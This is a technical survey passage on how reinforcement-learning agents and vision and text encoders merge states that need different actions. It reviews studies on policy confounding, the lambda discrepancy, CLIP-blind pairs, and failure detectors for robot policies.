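Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, trained agents in the Frozen T-Maze. The agent always sees its own location but sees a green or purple signal only at the start, so its input includes a stack of past observations. It must walk to the goal that matches the signal's colour. It earns 1 point for the right goal, loses 1 for the wrong one, and loses 0.1 per step.

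At first the agent has to remember the signal. With practice it settles on an upper route after green and a lower route after purple. Its location then shows which signal it saw, so the network can ignore the signal and still reach the right goal every time. Suau and colleagues added a patch of ice that made the agent slide from one route to the other. Agents trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that learns only from data gathered by the current policy, could no longer pick the right goal.

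Suau and colleagues call this *policy confounding*. The agent's own policy creates the correlation between location and signal, and the network then relies on that correlation. The signal was already in the agent's input, so a better sensor would not have helped.

They make this precise by treating a representation $\Phi$ as a choice of which variables to keep. A representation is *Markov* if the variables it keeps are enough to predict the reward and the next representation, for every state and action. In this maze, that takes the signal and the current location. A representation is *$\pi$-Markov* if the same holds only for the set of states $S^\pi$ that policy $\pi$ visits and the actions it takes there:

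$$R(s,a)=R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a)\quad\text{and}\quad \Pr(\Phi(s')\mid s,a)=\Pr{}^{\pi}(\Phi(s')\mid\Phi(s),a)\quad\text{for } s\in S^{\pi},\ \pi(a\mid s)>0.$$

A representation is *$\pi$-minimal* if dropping any further variable would break this condition. Once the agent has left the start on its usual route, location alone is $\pi$-minimal. For an agent that never moves, the $\pi$-minimal representation is empty, because the same thing happens at every step.

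One can test for confounding by comparing what happens when the agent walks to a place with what happens when something else moves it there. An agent that walks to the green goal by its usual route always earns 1 point. If something else moves it there, as the ice did in the experiment, it earns or loses 1 point, depending on the signal.

Two other mazes gave the same result. In Key2Door, the agent collects a key at one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other. In the test, it starts near the door without the key. In Diversion, one element of the observation shows which row the agent is in. The best route never enters the bottom row, but the test forces the agent into it. The agent observes the full state in Diversion, so policy confounding can occur even when no information is missing from the observations.

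PPO's score on the altered mazes rose and then fell as the agent committed to one route. The agent had used the variable and later stopped, so an agent that passes a test halfway through training may fail it at the end.

DQN, an algorithm that learns from a store of old and new experience, did well in all three altered mazes with a store of 100,000 steps. When Suau and colleagues cut the store to 10,000 steps, old routes dropped out of it and performance in the altered T-Maze declined. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones also kept PPO's performance from declining in the T-Maze, but random actions were not enough in Key2Door.

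### What the advantage function changes

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, found that a common part of training works against these habits. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make each sampled action more or less likely in proportion to a score. The score can be the action's Q-value or its *advantage*, which is the Q-value minus the average value $V$ of the state. Researchers introduced the subtraction to reduce noise. Suau showed that when $V$ comes from a representation that merges states, the advantage equals

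$$A(s,a)=\big(1-P(s,a\mid\Phi(s))\big)\big(Q(s,a)-\tilde Q\big).$$

Here $P(s,a\mid\Phi(s))$ is the share of visits to the representation $\Phi(s)$ in which the true state is $s$ and the action is $a$, and $\tilde Q$ is the average Q-value of all the other state-action pairs that share this representation. The weight is near 0 for a pair that accounts for almost every visit and near 1 for a rare pair.

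Suau considers a version of Key2Door in which the agent can see whether it has the key but represents only its location. If the agent takes the best action 90% of the time, it has the key on 99.9% of its visits to the cell next to the door. Moving right from that cell has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it. Training on Q-values therefore reinforces "move right" when the agent has the key and makes no correction when it doesn't. The corresponding advantages are 0.006 with the key and −0.994 without it, so one failure counts for more than a hundred successes.

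PPO agents trained on advantages did well in the altered versions of all three mazes, while agents trained on Q-values did poorly. Suau also flipped the signal in the T-Maze agents' input and measured how much their action probabilities changed. This is a version of the unchanged-output test. After 100,000 steps, the Q-value agent largely ignored the signal everywhere except at the start, while the advantage agent responded to it throughout the maze.

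PPO normally uses advantages, but it still failed in the 2023 experiments. Suau attributes this to most implementations normalising the advantages in each batch, which shifts and rescales them to a standard size. Late in training, most advantages are close to zero, and rescaling makes them large again. In the experiments, normalising did remove the benefit of using advantages.

Using the advantage doesn't change the average update, only the updates computed from limited samples. Larger batches helped the Q-value agents in two of the three mazes for a similar reason. Suau doesn't claim that the method is guaranteed to prevent confounding, and the evidence comes from three mazes designed to cause it.

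### A rare state that costs 20

A merge that does no harm under one policy can become dangerous when the policy changes. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, give an example with two merged states, a common one that the agent reaches with probability $1-p$ and a rare one that it reaches with probability $p$. The current policy nearly always takes a safe action, and the two states have almost the same value under it, so merging them looks reasonable. A second, risky action pays 2 in the common state and costs $2/p$ in the rare one. Taking it in both states returns on average

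$$(1-p)\cdot 2+p\cdot\Big(-\frac{2}{p}\Big)=-2p,$$

which is −0.2 when $p=0.1$. The agent gains 2 nine times out of ten and loses 20 the tenth time.

Limited exploration makes the risky action look good. Suppose the agent tries it on one visit in 1,000. Over 1,000 episodes, it has about a 59% chance of seeing the gain of 2 at least once, but less than a 10% chance of seeing the loss of 20. If it switches to the risky action on this evidence and keeps the same encoder, it does worse than before, even though the risky action is best in the common state.

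The merge is costly even if the agent never switches. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, calculate the unavoidable loss when two indistinguishable states have different best actions. If the states have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the wrong action costs at least $\Delta_1$ in one and $\Delta_2$ in the other, then no policy can bring its average loss below

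$$\min\{p_1\Delta_1,\ p_2\Delta_2\}.$$

Suppose the safe action gives a reward of 1 in both states. Playing safe then loses 1 in the common state, or $0.9\times 1=0.9$ on average. Playing the risky action loses 21 in the rare state, or $0.1\times 21=2.1$ on average. An agent that merges the states therefore does best by playing safe, but it still gets 0.9 less reward per episode than an agent that can tell them apart. Meng and colleagues also prove that the loss is zero exactly when a single action is best in all the states the agent might be in. This matches the condition that determines whether two states conflict when the overseer accepts only the best action.

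### Two cells in a pixel maze

Delgrange and colleagues built a maze with the same structure and gave the agent only raw 84-by-84-pixel images of it. Early on, the maze randomly sends the agent into a top corridor with probability 0.8 or a bottom corridor with probability 0.2. Each corridor has five cells, and each step to the right earns 1 point. In the last cell, the agent can also move up. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving up earns about 5.3 points in the top corridor and loses about 47 in the bottom one. This discount factor, which multiplies a reward by 0.99 for each step of delay, reproduces the paper's returns.

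| Policy | Return from the start |
|---|---|
| Up in the top corridor's last cell, otherwise right | 8.01 |
| Always right | 4.8 |
| Up in both last cells | −1.09 |

PPO gave the two last cells the same embedding and learned to go right in both, while the researchers' own algorithm, DeepSPI, kept the cells apart. Over ten runs of each algorithm, the median return was 4.8 for PPO and about 8 for DeepSPI. Both encoders could use 256 codes and the maze has only 16 states, so a shortage of codes does not explain why PPO merged the cells.

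A strict overseer would call PPO's merge a blind spot, because going right in the top corridor gives up about 4 points. An overseer who only wants to avoid disasters would accept going right in both corridors.

DeepSPI separates the cells because it also trains a *world model*, which predicts the reward and the next embedding from the current embedding and action. The model has two losses:

$$L_R=\mathbb{E}\,\big|R(s,a)-\bar R(\phi(s),a)\big|,\qquad L_P=\mathbb{E}\;W\big(\phi(s'),\ \bar P(\cdot\mid\phi(s),a)\big).$$

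$L_R$ is the average error in the predicted reward. $L_P$ compares the actual and predicted distributions of the next embedding using the Wasserstein distance $W$, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the two last cells share an embedding, the model predicts the same reward for moving up from either one. The true rewards differ by about 53, so the prediction is badly wrong in at least one corridor. The encoder can remove this error only by giving the cells different embeddings.

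DeepSPI subtracts the prediction errors from the advantage inside PPO's objective rather than simply adding these losses to PPO, because a change in the encoder also changes the policy that reads from it. This objective gives the agent no incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set ratio in one update, so the encoder and the policy have to change gradually.

The accompanying theorem limits how much the values of two nearby embeddings can differ. Let $V$ be the value under the updated policy and $d$ the distance between embeddings. Let $K$ bound how steeply the world model's values change with distance, and let $\rho$ be the largest factor by which the update raises any action's probability. If $\rho$ is below $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and some conditions on the world model hold, then for states the old policy visits,

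$$|V(s_1)-V(s_2)|\le K\,d\big(\phi(s_1),\phi(s_2)\big)+\varepsilon$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where

$$\delta=\frac{4\,(L_R+\gamma K L_P)}{\varepsilon\,(1/\rho-\gamma)}.$$

If two states have the same embedding, their values differ by at most $\varepsilon$, except with probability at most $\delta$. But $\delta$ is small only when the losses are tiny. With $\gamma=0.99$ and no change of policy, keeping $\delta$ to 0.1 for a tolerance of 1 point requires a combined loss of at most 0.00025. The probability $\delta$ is also measured over the states the agent visits, so a sufficiently rare state can be an exception.

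The theorem also concerns values, but a blind spot depends on actions. When the agent always goes right, the two last cells have the same value, so the theorem allows them to share an embedding. The reward loss trains the encoder to separate them only while the agent still sometimes tries moving up.

Delgrange and colleagues then tested DeepSPI on 57 Atari games, where it matched or beat PPO overall but took more than three times as long to train. They measured scores and prediction errors but did not determine which game states either agent had merged.

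### Comparing two estimates of the same value

Merged states also have a detectable effect on an agent's value estimates. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024) use this effect in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* to detect merging from rewards alone, without knowing the true states.

An agent can estimate the value of a situation in two ways. The *Monte Carlo* method plays each episode to the end and averages the total rewards. *Bootstrapping* looks only one step ahead and relies on the agent's existing estimate for the rest:

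$$V(z_t)\leftarrow r_t+\gamma V(z_{t+1}).$$

$z_t$ is the agent's representation at step $t$, and $r_t$ is the reward. Bootstrapping assumes that $z_{t+1}$ contains everything about the past that affects future rewards. If it does, both methods give the same value. If $z_{t+1}$ merges several true states, $V(z_{t+1})$ averages over them, so the estimate does not depend on which one this episode reached.

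A parameter $\lambda$ blends the two methods. Let $g^{(n)}$ be the estimate that uses $n$ real rewards before bootstrapping. The blended estimate is

$$V^{\lambda}(z_t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[(1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\lambda^{n-1}g^{(n)}\Big],$$

so $\lambda=0$ is pure one-step bootstrapping, and in the limit $\lambda=1$ is Monte Carlo. The *lambda discrepancy* is the size of the gap between the Q-values for two settings:

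$$\Lambda=\lVert Q^{\lambda_1}-Q^{\lambda_2}\rVert.$$

In practice, this can be the root-mean-square gap over the situations and actions the agent encounters.

Allen and colleagues illustrate the gap between Monte Carlo and bootstrapped value estimates with another T-shaped maze. The first square is blue or red with equal probability, but the corridor squares after it all look the same, and the junction looks the same in both cases. Going up at the junction gives a reward of 4 after blue and −0.1 after red. For an agent that always goes up, with no discounting, Monte Carlo estimation gives the blue square a value of 4 and the red square −0.1. Bootstrapping gives the junction a value of $(4-0.1)/2=1.95$ and carries it back along the corridor, so both starting squares also get 1.95. The two estimates therefore differ by 2.05 at each starting square.

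Both methods give 1.95 at the junction, where the merge that matters occurs. Their values differ at the start, where the agent could still see the colour. A large discrepancy therefore indicates that the agent loses useful information at some later point, but does not show where.

Allen and colleagues prove that the discrepancy is zero if each observation comes from only one true state. They also prove that if any policy produces a nonzero discrepancy, almost every policy does. This proof uses the same argument as the injectivity proof for language models, but applies it to the policy's action probabilities instead of a model's weights.

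In the maze, the discrepancy grew as they made the observations more ambiguous. They then gave agents a small memory on several classic problems and adjusted it to reduce the discrepancy, which helped the agents earn more reward. They also added the discrepancy as a training loss to a PPO agent with a recurrent network, which improved its performance on all four large problems they tested: Battleship, PacMan with short-range sensors, and two sizes of RockSample, in which a rover must work out which rocks are worth collecting. On the larger RockSample map, agents trained without the added loss learned to leave immediately for a guaranteed 10 points and never learned to score more.

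In these large tests, the two value estimates were computed from the recurrent network's internal state, so the researchers applied the discrepancy to the agent's own embedding. But they used it to train the agent and did not audit a finished agent or check which embeddings the discrepancy flagged. An auditor could freeze a trained agent and fit two new value heads to its embeddings. The theorems assume that the estimates have converged, though, so a gap between the heads could also mean that one had not converged.

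Bootstrapping from merged states can itself harm learning. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) studied an exactly solvable control problem in which part of the state is hidden. The best policy available to the agent had a control cost only 10.4% higher than that of an ideal controller that observed everything, but training ended far from that policy. Variation caused by the hidden part distorted the value estimates, and the error carried over to the policy. Looking further ahead before relying on those estimates removed the problem. An agent that can't observe the full state may therefore act badly even when its observations are enough for it to act nearly optimally.

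### Merges that leave no gap

The discrepancy can be zero even when states are merged, as in Allen and colleagues' Parity Check example. The agent sees red or blue, then pink or cyan, and then a white junction. Going up is right after red and pink or after blue and cyan, and going down is right otherwise. All four sequences are equally likely. Neither color alone helps predict the right direction, so every observation has an expected return of zero whichever way the agent estimates it. The discrepancy is therefore zero for every policy, although the junction merges states that need opposite actions.

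Such cases seem fragile. Changing the starting-state probabilities produced a gap, and so did letting the agent wait at one of the colours. Almost any randomly chosen one-bit memory also revealed the problem, because remembering red makes pink informative. Allen and colleagues therefore recommend adding a little random memory before measuring.

Memory does not help if the agent reaches the merged states in fixed proportions and nothing beforehand indicates which one it will reach. Allen and colleagues prove that this situation is equivalent to one with a random outcome and no hidden state. The two-state example from *Deep SPI* is such a case, and Monte Carlo and bootstrapping both value its risky action at −0.2, so the discrepancy between them is zero. If the camera image shows which state the agent is in but the encoder discards that information, the agent has a blind spot that the discrepancy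 cannot detect.

Policy confounding also hides merges. A $\pi$-Markov representation contains everything needed to predict rewards along the agent's usual route, so bootstrapping works perfectly there. A Frozen T-Maze agent that has forgotten the signal would show no gap after the first step until something pushed it off course. This is consistent with the theorem about almost every policy, because policies that never take certain actions occupy no volume in the space of all policies. An auditor can expose these merges by making the agent act at random some of the time, which is easy in a maze but not on a public road.

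### Why novelty and disagreement alarms stay silent

Two common alarms also work without labels. A novelty alarm measures how far an input is from the training data, and an ensemble alarm measures how much several trained networks disagree. Both respond to unfamiliar situations, so they can miss cases where an agent merges states it has seen many times. In the pixel maze, the agent enters the bottom corridor in one episode out of five. The ice in the Frozen T-Maze moves the agent between familiar cells, and Suau and colleagues stress that the resulting paths are also likely to occur in the original maze.

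When the agent's encoder maps a rare state and a common state to the same embedding, a novelty detector that takes those embeddings as input gives both states the same score. An ensemble of heads on a shared encoder has the same limitation. A detector that takes raw images as input can distinguish the two corridors, but both are in its training data, so there is no reason for it to flag either one.

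Giving each member of an ensemble its own encoder helps if some encoders keep the variable that others drop. However, if they all train on trajectories where the variable is redundant, that redundancy can lead all of them to drop it. PPO's merge in the pixel maze was the typical result of ten separate runs, so most members of an ensemble of those agents would go right.

More data can make disagreement between the networks an even weaker warning. In the two-state example, every network that observes the risky action often enough will settle on an average return of −0.2. The networks then agree because they have all estimated the average well, although the action never returns −0.2. A model that predicts the whole distribution of returns would show two peaks, at 2 and −20, which is a useful warning. A lottery with the same odds would produce the same peaks, so somebody still has to check whether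 the agent's observation contained anything that could have distinguished the two outcomes.

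## Comparing one encoder with another, for images and text

An encoder trained on different data, or by a different method, may have kept a variable that the agent's encoder dropped, so comparing the two can expose a merge. The comparison needs no feature list or human labels. Researchers run a large collection of inputs through both encoders and pick out the pairs that the agent's encoder places close together but the other, the *reference encoder*, places far apart.

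In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran this search on CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI trained on captioned images from the web so that each image's embedding lies near its caption's. Captions seldom include which way a dog is facing, so this training does little to make the image encoder record it. The reference encoder was DINOv2, which was trained on images without text. Many models that answer questions about images get their visual input from CLIP, so a merge in CLIP could affect all of them.

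### Finding pairs that CLIP merges

Tong and colleagues measured closeness by *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

It is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers searched two large image collections, ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, for pairs of images $x$ and $x'$ with

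$$\cos\big(\phi(x),\phi(x')\big)>0.95\quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(\phi_{\text{ref}}(x),\phi_{\text{ref}}(x')\big)<0.6,$$

where $\phi$ is CLIP's image encoder and $\phi_{\text{ref}}$ is DINOv2. That means an angle of less than about 18 degrees in CLIP and more than about 53 degrees in DINOv2. They call the results *CLIP-blind pairs*.

Cosine similarity removes one weakness of the closeness definition, because multiplying every embedding by 10 doesn't change the similarity. Adding the same vector to every embedding does change it, even if the head can subtract that vector without losing information. A similarity of 0.95 can therefore be unusually high for one encoder and ordinary for another. *Unveiling Glitches* (2024) instead describes a search by rank, which lists each image's ten nearest neighbours under CLIP and under DINOv2 and looks for images where the two lists differ.

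People were involved only after the search, when Tong and colleagues looked at the pairs, worked out what differed, and wrote simple questions about it, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. These questions make up the MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns) benchmark, which has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing scores 25%. A model that gives the same answer for both images in every pair gets half the questions right but scores zero. MMVP is therefore similar to the unchanged-output test, except that it compares answers instead of actions.

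In late 2023, GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading model for images, got 38.7% of the pairs right. Google's Gemini also beat guessing, but the other models did not. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that feeds the output of CLIP's image encoder to a language model, scored 24.7%. Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, which would be about 92% of pairs if their mistakes were independent. GPT-4V's score changed little when the options were swapped (40.3%) or labelled with numbers instead of letters (37.3%). These models are long out of date. The images were also chosen because one version of CLIP handled them badly, so the scores don't measure how often such errors occur on ordinary photographs.

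Tong and colleagues then gave the questions to GPT-4 and asked it for general patterns. It came up with nine:

- orientation and direction
- presence of specific features
- state and condition
- quantity and count
- position and relation to other things
- colour and appearance
- structure and physical characteristics
- text
- viewpoint and perspective

This goes further than the 2021 mask, which was limited to features already on the overseer's list. A person still had to notice each difference, but only among the few pairs the search had selected from a huge collection.

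A second benchmark, MMVP-VLM, has 15 pairs for each pattern and tests CLIP itself, which must match two images to two captions. The version of CLIP used in the search scored 19.3%. Among ten CLIP-type models of up to 5 billion parameters, the best scored 39.3%. Larger models and more data helped with colour and state, but no model got more than 4 of the 15 orientation pairs right.

LLaVA-1.5 tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP, with a correlation of 0.87 across the nine patterns. Tong and colleagues conclude that models built on the encoder inherit its weaknesses. But Google's Bard, a closed system, had a correlation of 0.79 with CLIP, so part of the correlation may arise because some patterns are hard for any model.

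### Repairing the encoder

If the encoder is at fault, adding a better one should help. Tong and colleagues tried this on the original LLaVA, which scored 5.5% on MMVP. Mixing in DINOv2's output raised the score to 18.7% when DINOv2 supplied three quarters of the mixture, but the model became worse at following instructions. Alternating the two encoders' outputs gave 16.7% without harming instruction following. DINOv2 alone gave 13.4%, which is below chance, even though it places the images in every pair far apart. A large distance in the reference encoder therefore doesn't guarantee that a head can extract the particular difference people noticed, because DINOv2 may have separated the images based on something else.

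Later repairs changed CLIP's encoder instead. *un2CLIP* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) started from an image generator that takes a CLIP embedding as its input. The generator can draw several different pictures from one embedding, and they vary in whatever the embedding does not specify, which gives another way to see what an encoder ignores without labels. *un2CLIP* froze the generator and adjusted the encoder so that the generator could reconstruct the original images better. CLIP's score on MMVP-VLM rose from 19.3% to 32.6%, and LLaVA-1.5's score on MMVP rose from 24.7% to 31.3% with the new encoder. On orientation, however, CLIP fell from two correct pairs out of 15 to none.

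Adjusting the generator along with the encoder gave the best reconstructions but only 27.4% on MMVP-VLM. The embeddings retained more of the image, but they drifted away from those of CLIP's text encoder, which made them harder to match with text.

Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models*, turned the disagreement between the encoders into a training loss:

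$$\min_{\phi}\; w\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(k_1(\phi(x),\phi(x'))-k_2(\phi_{\text{ref}}(x),\phi_{\text{ref}}(x'))\big)^2\Big]+\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\rVert^2.$$

The kernels $k_1$ and $k_2$ measure how similar two embeddings are. The first term trains CLIP so that the similarity between its embeddings of two images is close to the similarity between DINOv2's. The second keeps each CLIP embedding near its original value, $\phi_0(x)$, so that the text encoder and other models built on CLIP still work. The weight $w$ balances the two terms.

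Repairing the encoder produced modest gains. On a test of counting objects, CLIP's accuracy at matching images to captions rose from 19.4% to 21.1%, while the accuracy of a linear probe trained on the embeddings rose from 41.3% to 49.7%. Even before the repair, the probe was more than twice as accurate as caption matching, so the embeddings already contained much of the information about number.

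### When another reader recovers the difference

Suppose an encoder gives two images the embeddings $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$. Their cosine similarity is $99/101$, or about 0.98, which is above the threshold for a CLIP-blind pair. A head that uses only the second number can still tell them apart. The similarity is high because the images have a lot in common, and it doesn't show that the encoder has lost what distinguishes them.

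Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, tested this objection on pairs of photographs in which one household object lies to the left of another in one photograph and to its right in the other. CLIP got both photographs right in 1.9% of the pairs. It picked the correct caption for 49% of the individual photographs, so in about 94% of pairs it picked the same caption for both. LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same image encoder with the same frozen weights, got 93.2% of the pairs right. The encoder had therefore kept the difference between left and right, but CLIP's caption matching didn't use it.

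But LLaVA-1.5 uses a different part of the encoder's output than CLIP does. The encoder produces one vector for each of the image's 576 patches, plus one summary vector. LLaVA-1.5 uses the patch vectors, while CLIP matches captions using only the summary vector, which Tong and colleagues also used to measure similarity. When Li, Koh and Du trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 on the summary vector alone, it got 8.7% of the left/right pairs right, against 68.9% for a version trained the same way on the patch vectors.

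The objection therefore refutes the claim that CLIP's encoder as a whole discards these differences, but not the claim that its summary vector does. Even a language model with 7 billion parameters, far larger than the head of a typical game or robot agent, failed to recover them from that vector. A CLIP-blind pair is still a serious warning for an agent that acts on a single summary vector, but it is much weaker evidence of a blind spot in an agent that reads the patches.

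A single vector can distinguish left from right if the encoder receives the question in advance. Li, Koh and Du fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 to output one vector per image and compared these vectors with captions by cosine similarity. The model matched 95.1% of the pairs correctly when the prompt included the question about left and right, but none when the prompt was a generic instruction to represent the image. This is a problem for agents because most encoders have to summarise each observation without any indication of which detail will matter.

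Other readers recovered less on the CLIP-blind pairs themselves. Under Li, Koh and Du's scoring method, CLIP got 14.0% of the MMVP pairs right, LLaVA-1.5 got 36.0%, and the best of the other models with the same frozen encoder got 50.0%. Li, Koh and Du also gained about 6 points by changing only how LLaVA-1.5 chooses its words, giving the image more weight. Some of the failures on MMVP therefore come from the reader, but even the best reader failed on half of the pairs.

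*VisualScratchpad* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) traced two MMVP failures in a later model, LLaVA-Next. It used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites each embedding as a long list of numbers, most of them zero, in which many entries correspond to a recognisable concept. In one image, a gloved hand holds a cup, but the model answered that the cup was on a surface. The entry for gloves was active, so the encoder had detected the glove, but the model didn't use that information. It answered correctly when the question mentioned "a hand with a mitten", although that wording also hints at the answer. In the other image, an elderly person stands with a walking frame, but the model answered "sitting". Entries for wheelchairs and sitting were active, and setting them to zero changed the answer to "standing".

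Both images come from a benchmark meant to expose what encoders miss. The language model ignored a useful cue in the first image and relied on a false one in the second, so neither failure looks like a simple loss of information. The cases are hand-picked, so they don't show how common either problem is.

*Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) tested cosine similarity more generally. Researchers had argued that CLIP's similarities between images are badly calibrated because its training compares images only with text. They cited cases where two photographs of cats are less similar to each other than a photograph of a cat is to one of a dog. The study compared SigLIP, which trains only on image–text comparisons, with SigLIP2, which also trains on comparisons between images. Both showed the same pattern, so the lack of image-to-image comparisons in training cannot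 be the cause. The high similarity between a cat and a dog may also be correct, since photographs of the two on the same sofa have much in common.

### Sentences about the same object

Text embeddings have a similar problem, since two sentences about the same object can lie close together even if they describe different states. A language model almost never gives two prompts exactly the same hidden state, but that doesn't solve the problem, which depends on the relative distances between sentences.

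*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this in text-based environments, including household tasks and block stacking. A language model turns the text into a list of objects and their attributes, such as a mug and its location. An embedding model then compares this list with the goal, and their similarity serves as the reward. If the embedding model confuses two states, the reward will be wrong.

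To check for such confusions, they built triplets from recorded states. Each has a sentence $s$, a paraphrase $s^{+}$ written by a language model, and a sentence $s^{-}$ from the same episode that describes a different object or a contradictory state. An embedding model passes if

$$\cos\big(\phi(s),\phi(s^{+})\big)>\cos\big(\phi(s),\phi(s^{-})\big).$$

The way the triplets are made determines which sentences should be closer, so no reference encoder is needed. Comparing two similarities within one encoder also makes a threshold unnecessary.

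| Embedding model | Triplets passed | Reward error |
|---|---|---|
| nli-distilroberta-base-v2 | 83% | 0.31 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 81% | 0.30 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 78% | 0.33 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 76% | 0.32 |
| embeddinggemma-300m | 67% | 0.45 |

Random guessing would pass half of the triplets. The reward error is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between predicted and true rewards. It is 0 when the two are perfectly correlated and about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated.

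One triplet starts from the sentence "The tissuebox 1 is examined". The paraphrase has the agent holding the tissue box under a lamp, and the third sentence places the box on a side table. Both all-MiniLM and all-mpnet ranked the paraphrase closer to the first sentence, but embeddinggemma ranked the side-table sentence closer. All the models that Shen and colleagues compared on a block-stacking triplet passed it, including embeddinggemma. That triplet tested whether a model could distinguish a blue block on an orange block from an agent holding the blue block while standing over the orange one.

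Shen and colleagues suggest that embeddinggemma groups sentences by topic, while the more successful models respond to whether the sentences can both be true. They credit training on *natural language inference*, which means deciding whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and the model with the highest score is named after that task. Size doesn't explain the ranking, since all-MiniLM uses only 384 numbers per sentence. But they compared ready-made models that differ in many ways, so their explanation is a plausible guess. The tissue-box example is also less clear than it looks, because a box on a table contradicts "examined" only if examining it means holding it under the lamp, which is a rule of the game and not part of the sentence's ordinary meaning.

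The paper also reports that models with higher triplet accuracy consistently gave better rewards, but the table supports this only loosely. Four of the models have nearly the same reward error, and ranking them by it gives a different order from ranking them by triplet accuracy. Most of the relationship comes from one model, embeddinggemma.

Splitting the text into attributes made a bigger difference than choosing among the four better models. With the raw text of each observation, the average reward error was 0.57. Keeping only the relevant sentences reduced it to 0.43, grouping them by object to 0.35, and listing each attribute separately to 0.30. When "blue mug on the table" is embedded as a whole, the colour obscures a change of location, which embedding each attribute separately avoids. CLIP's summary vector has much the same weakness for images, where using patches helps to preserve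 the difference.

The two-encoder search would also work on text. A model trained on natural language inference could be the reference for embeddinggemma, and the search would run over state descriptions from an agent's rollouts. The reference would be imperfect, since even the best model in the table gets about one triplet in six wrong.

### From a list of pairs to an agent's blind spots

The search cannot find merges that both encoders share, because it discards every pair that the reference also places close together. Different training makes shared merges less likely but doesn't rule them out. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes images with a few scattered marks and no recognisable content whose embeddings match those of chosen target images. The result holds for both OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. If the same image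 matches its target in both encoders, the search will not flag the pair.

Using several reference encoders reduces this risk. In a simulator, the true state can fully replace the reference, and on a robot, a second sensor such as lidar can partly replace it. A second sensor also helps when the camera image lacks the distinction, because no reference encoder can recover it from that image.

The search also can't tell whether a difference matters, and DINOv2 may place two streets far apart just because their trees differ. Turning the pairs into a list of blind spots takes further steps:

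1. Take the inputs from the agent's own rollouts, and measure similarity in the embedding that its head actually reads. For an agent with memory, the inputs should be whole histories, because two identical frames can follow different events.
2. Ask an overseer which actions are acceptable in each situation, and keep the pairs that have none in common. This step does need human labels, but only for the pairs the search has found.
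3. Run the agent on both inputs and apply the unchanged-output test to its actions.
4. Train a new head on the frozen encoder to see whether the encoder or the old head is responsible.

For a driving agent with an overseer who rejects needless stops, the first three steps would sort pairs like this:

| Pair the search has flagged | Acceptable action in common? | Agent's actions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
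| Two streets with different trees | Yes | The same | Harmless merge |
| Ambulance and white car | No | The same | Blind spot |
| Green light and red light | No | Different, both acceptable | The head recovers the difference |
| Green light and red light | No | Different, both unacceptable | An error, but not a merge |

A confirmed pair also gives only two points in a blind spot, which is a region. Checking the neighbours of each pair shows how far the region extends, and grouping pairs by what differs, as GPT-4 did for MMVP, can give it a name. The rollouts show how often the agent enters the region, except in situations too rare to appear in them. If we can estimate how much reward each wrong action loses, we can then use the bound from Meng and colleagues to rank the blind spots by how much reward the agent is certain to lose in each.

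## Detectors trained on labelled robot runs

Searching for merged pairs requires no labels, but a person then has to judge every pair. The 2018 classifier was trained on labelled behaviour to predict where the agent would go wrong. Its closest current counterpart is a small network that takes a robot policy's embeddings or actions as input while the robot works and predicts whether the attempt will fail.

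Most of these policies are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs). A VLA takes camera images, a written instruction and the robot's current position, and outputs motor commands, often as an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future actions. It learns mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations rather than by trial and error. The definition of a blind spot still applies, because it requires only an embedding, an action and an overseer. Imitation can produce merges much as reward does, because training does not push the policy to keep a variable that never affected the demonstrators' actions. The labels are coarser, since they record only whether a whole rollout succeeded, whereas the 2018 overseer judged single actions.

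### How SAFE turns embeddings into an alarm

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) starts from a plot of one VLA's embeddings on ten simulated tasks. Failing rollouts from different tasks ended up in the same region. One rollout stayed outside that region until the robot dropped a pot, then moved into it.

Their detector works in four steps:

1. Run the policy many times on several tasks, and give each rollout one label, $y=1$ for failure or $y=0$ for success. Nobody marks the moment when things went wrong.
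2. At each time step $t$, take the vectors from the policy's last layer, just before it computes an action, and combine them into one embedding $e_t$.
3. Feed the embeddings so far to a network of one or two layers, which outputs a failure score $s_t$.
4. Raise an alarm when $s_t$ exceeds a threshold, which varies over the course of the rollout.

The simpler version, SAFE-MLP, scores each embedding separately and adds up the results:

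$$s_t=\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big).$$

Here $g$ is the small network and $\sigma$ maps its output to a value between 0 and 1. Training raises the score at every step of a failed rollout and lowers it at every step of a successful one. The other version, SAFE-LSTM, uses a recurrent network, so its score can depend on the order of events.

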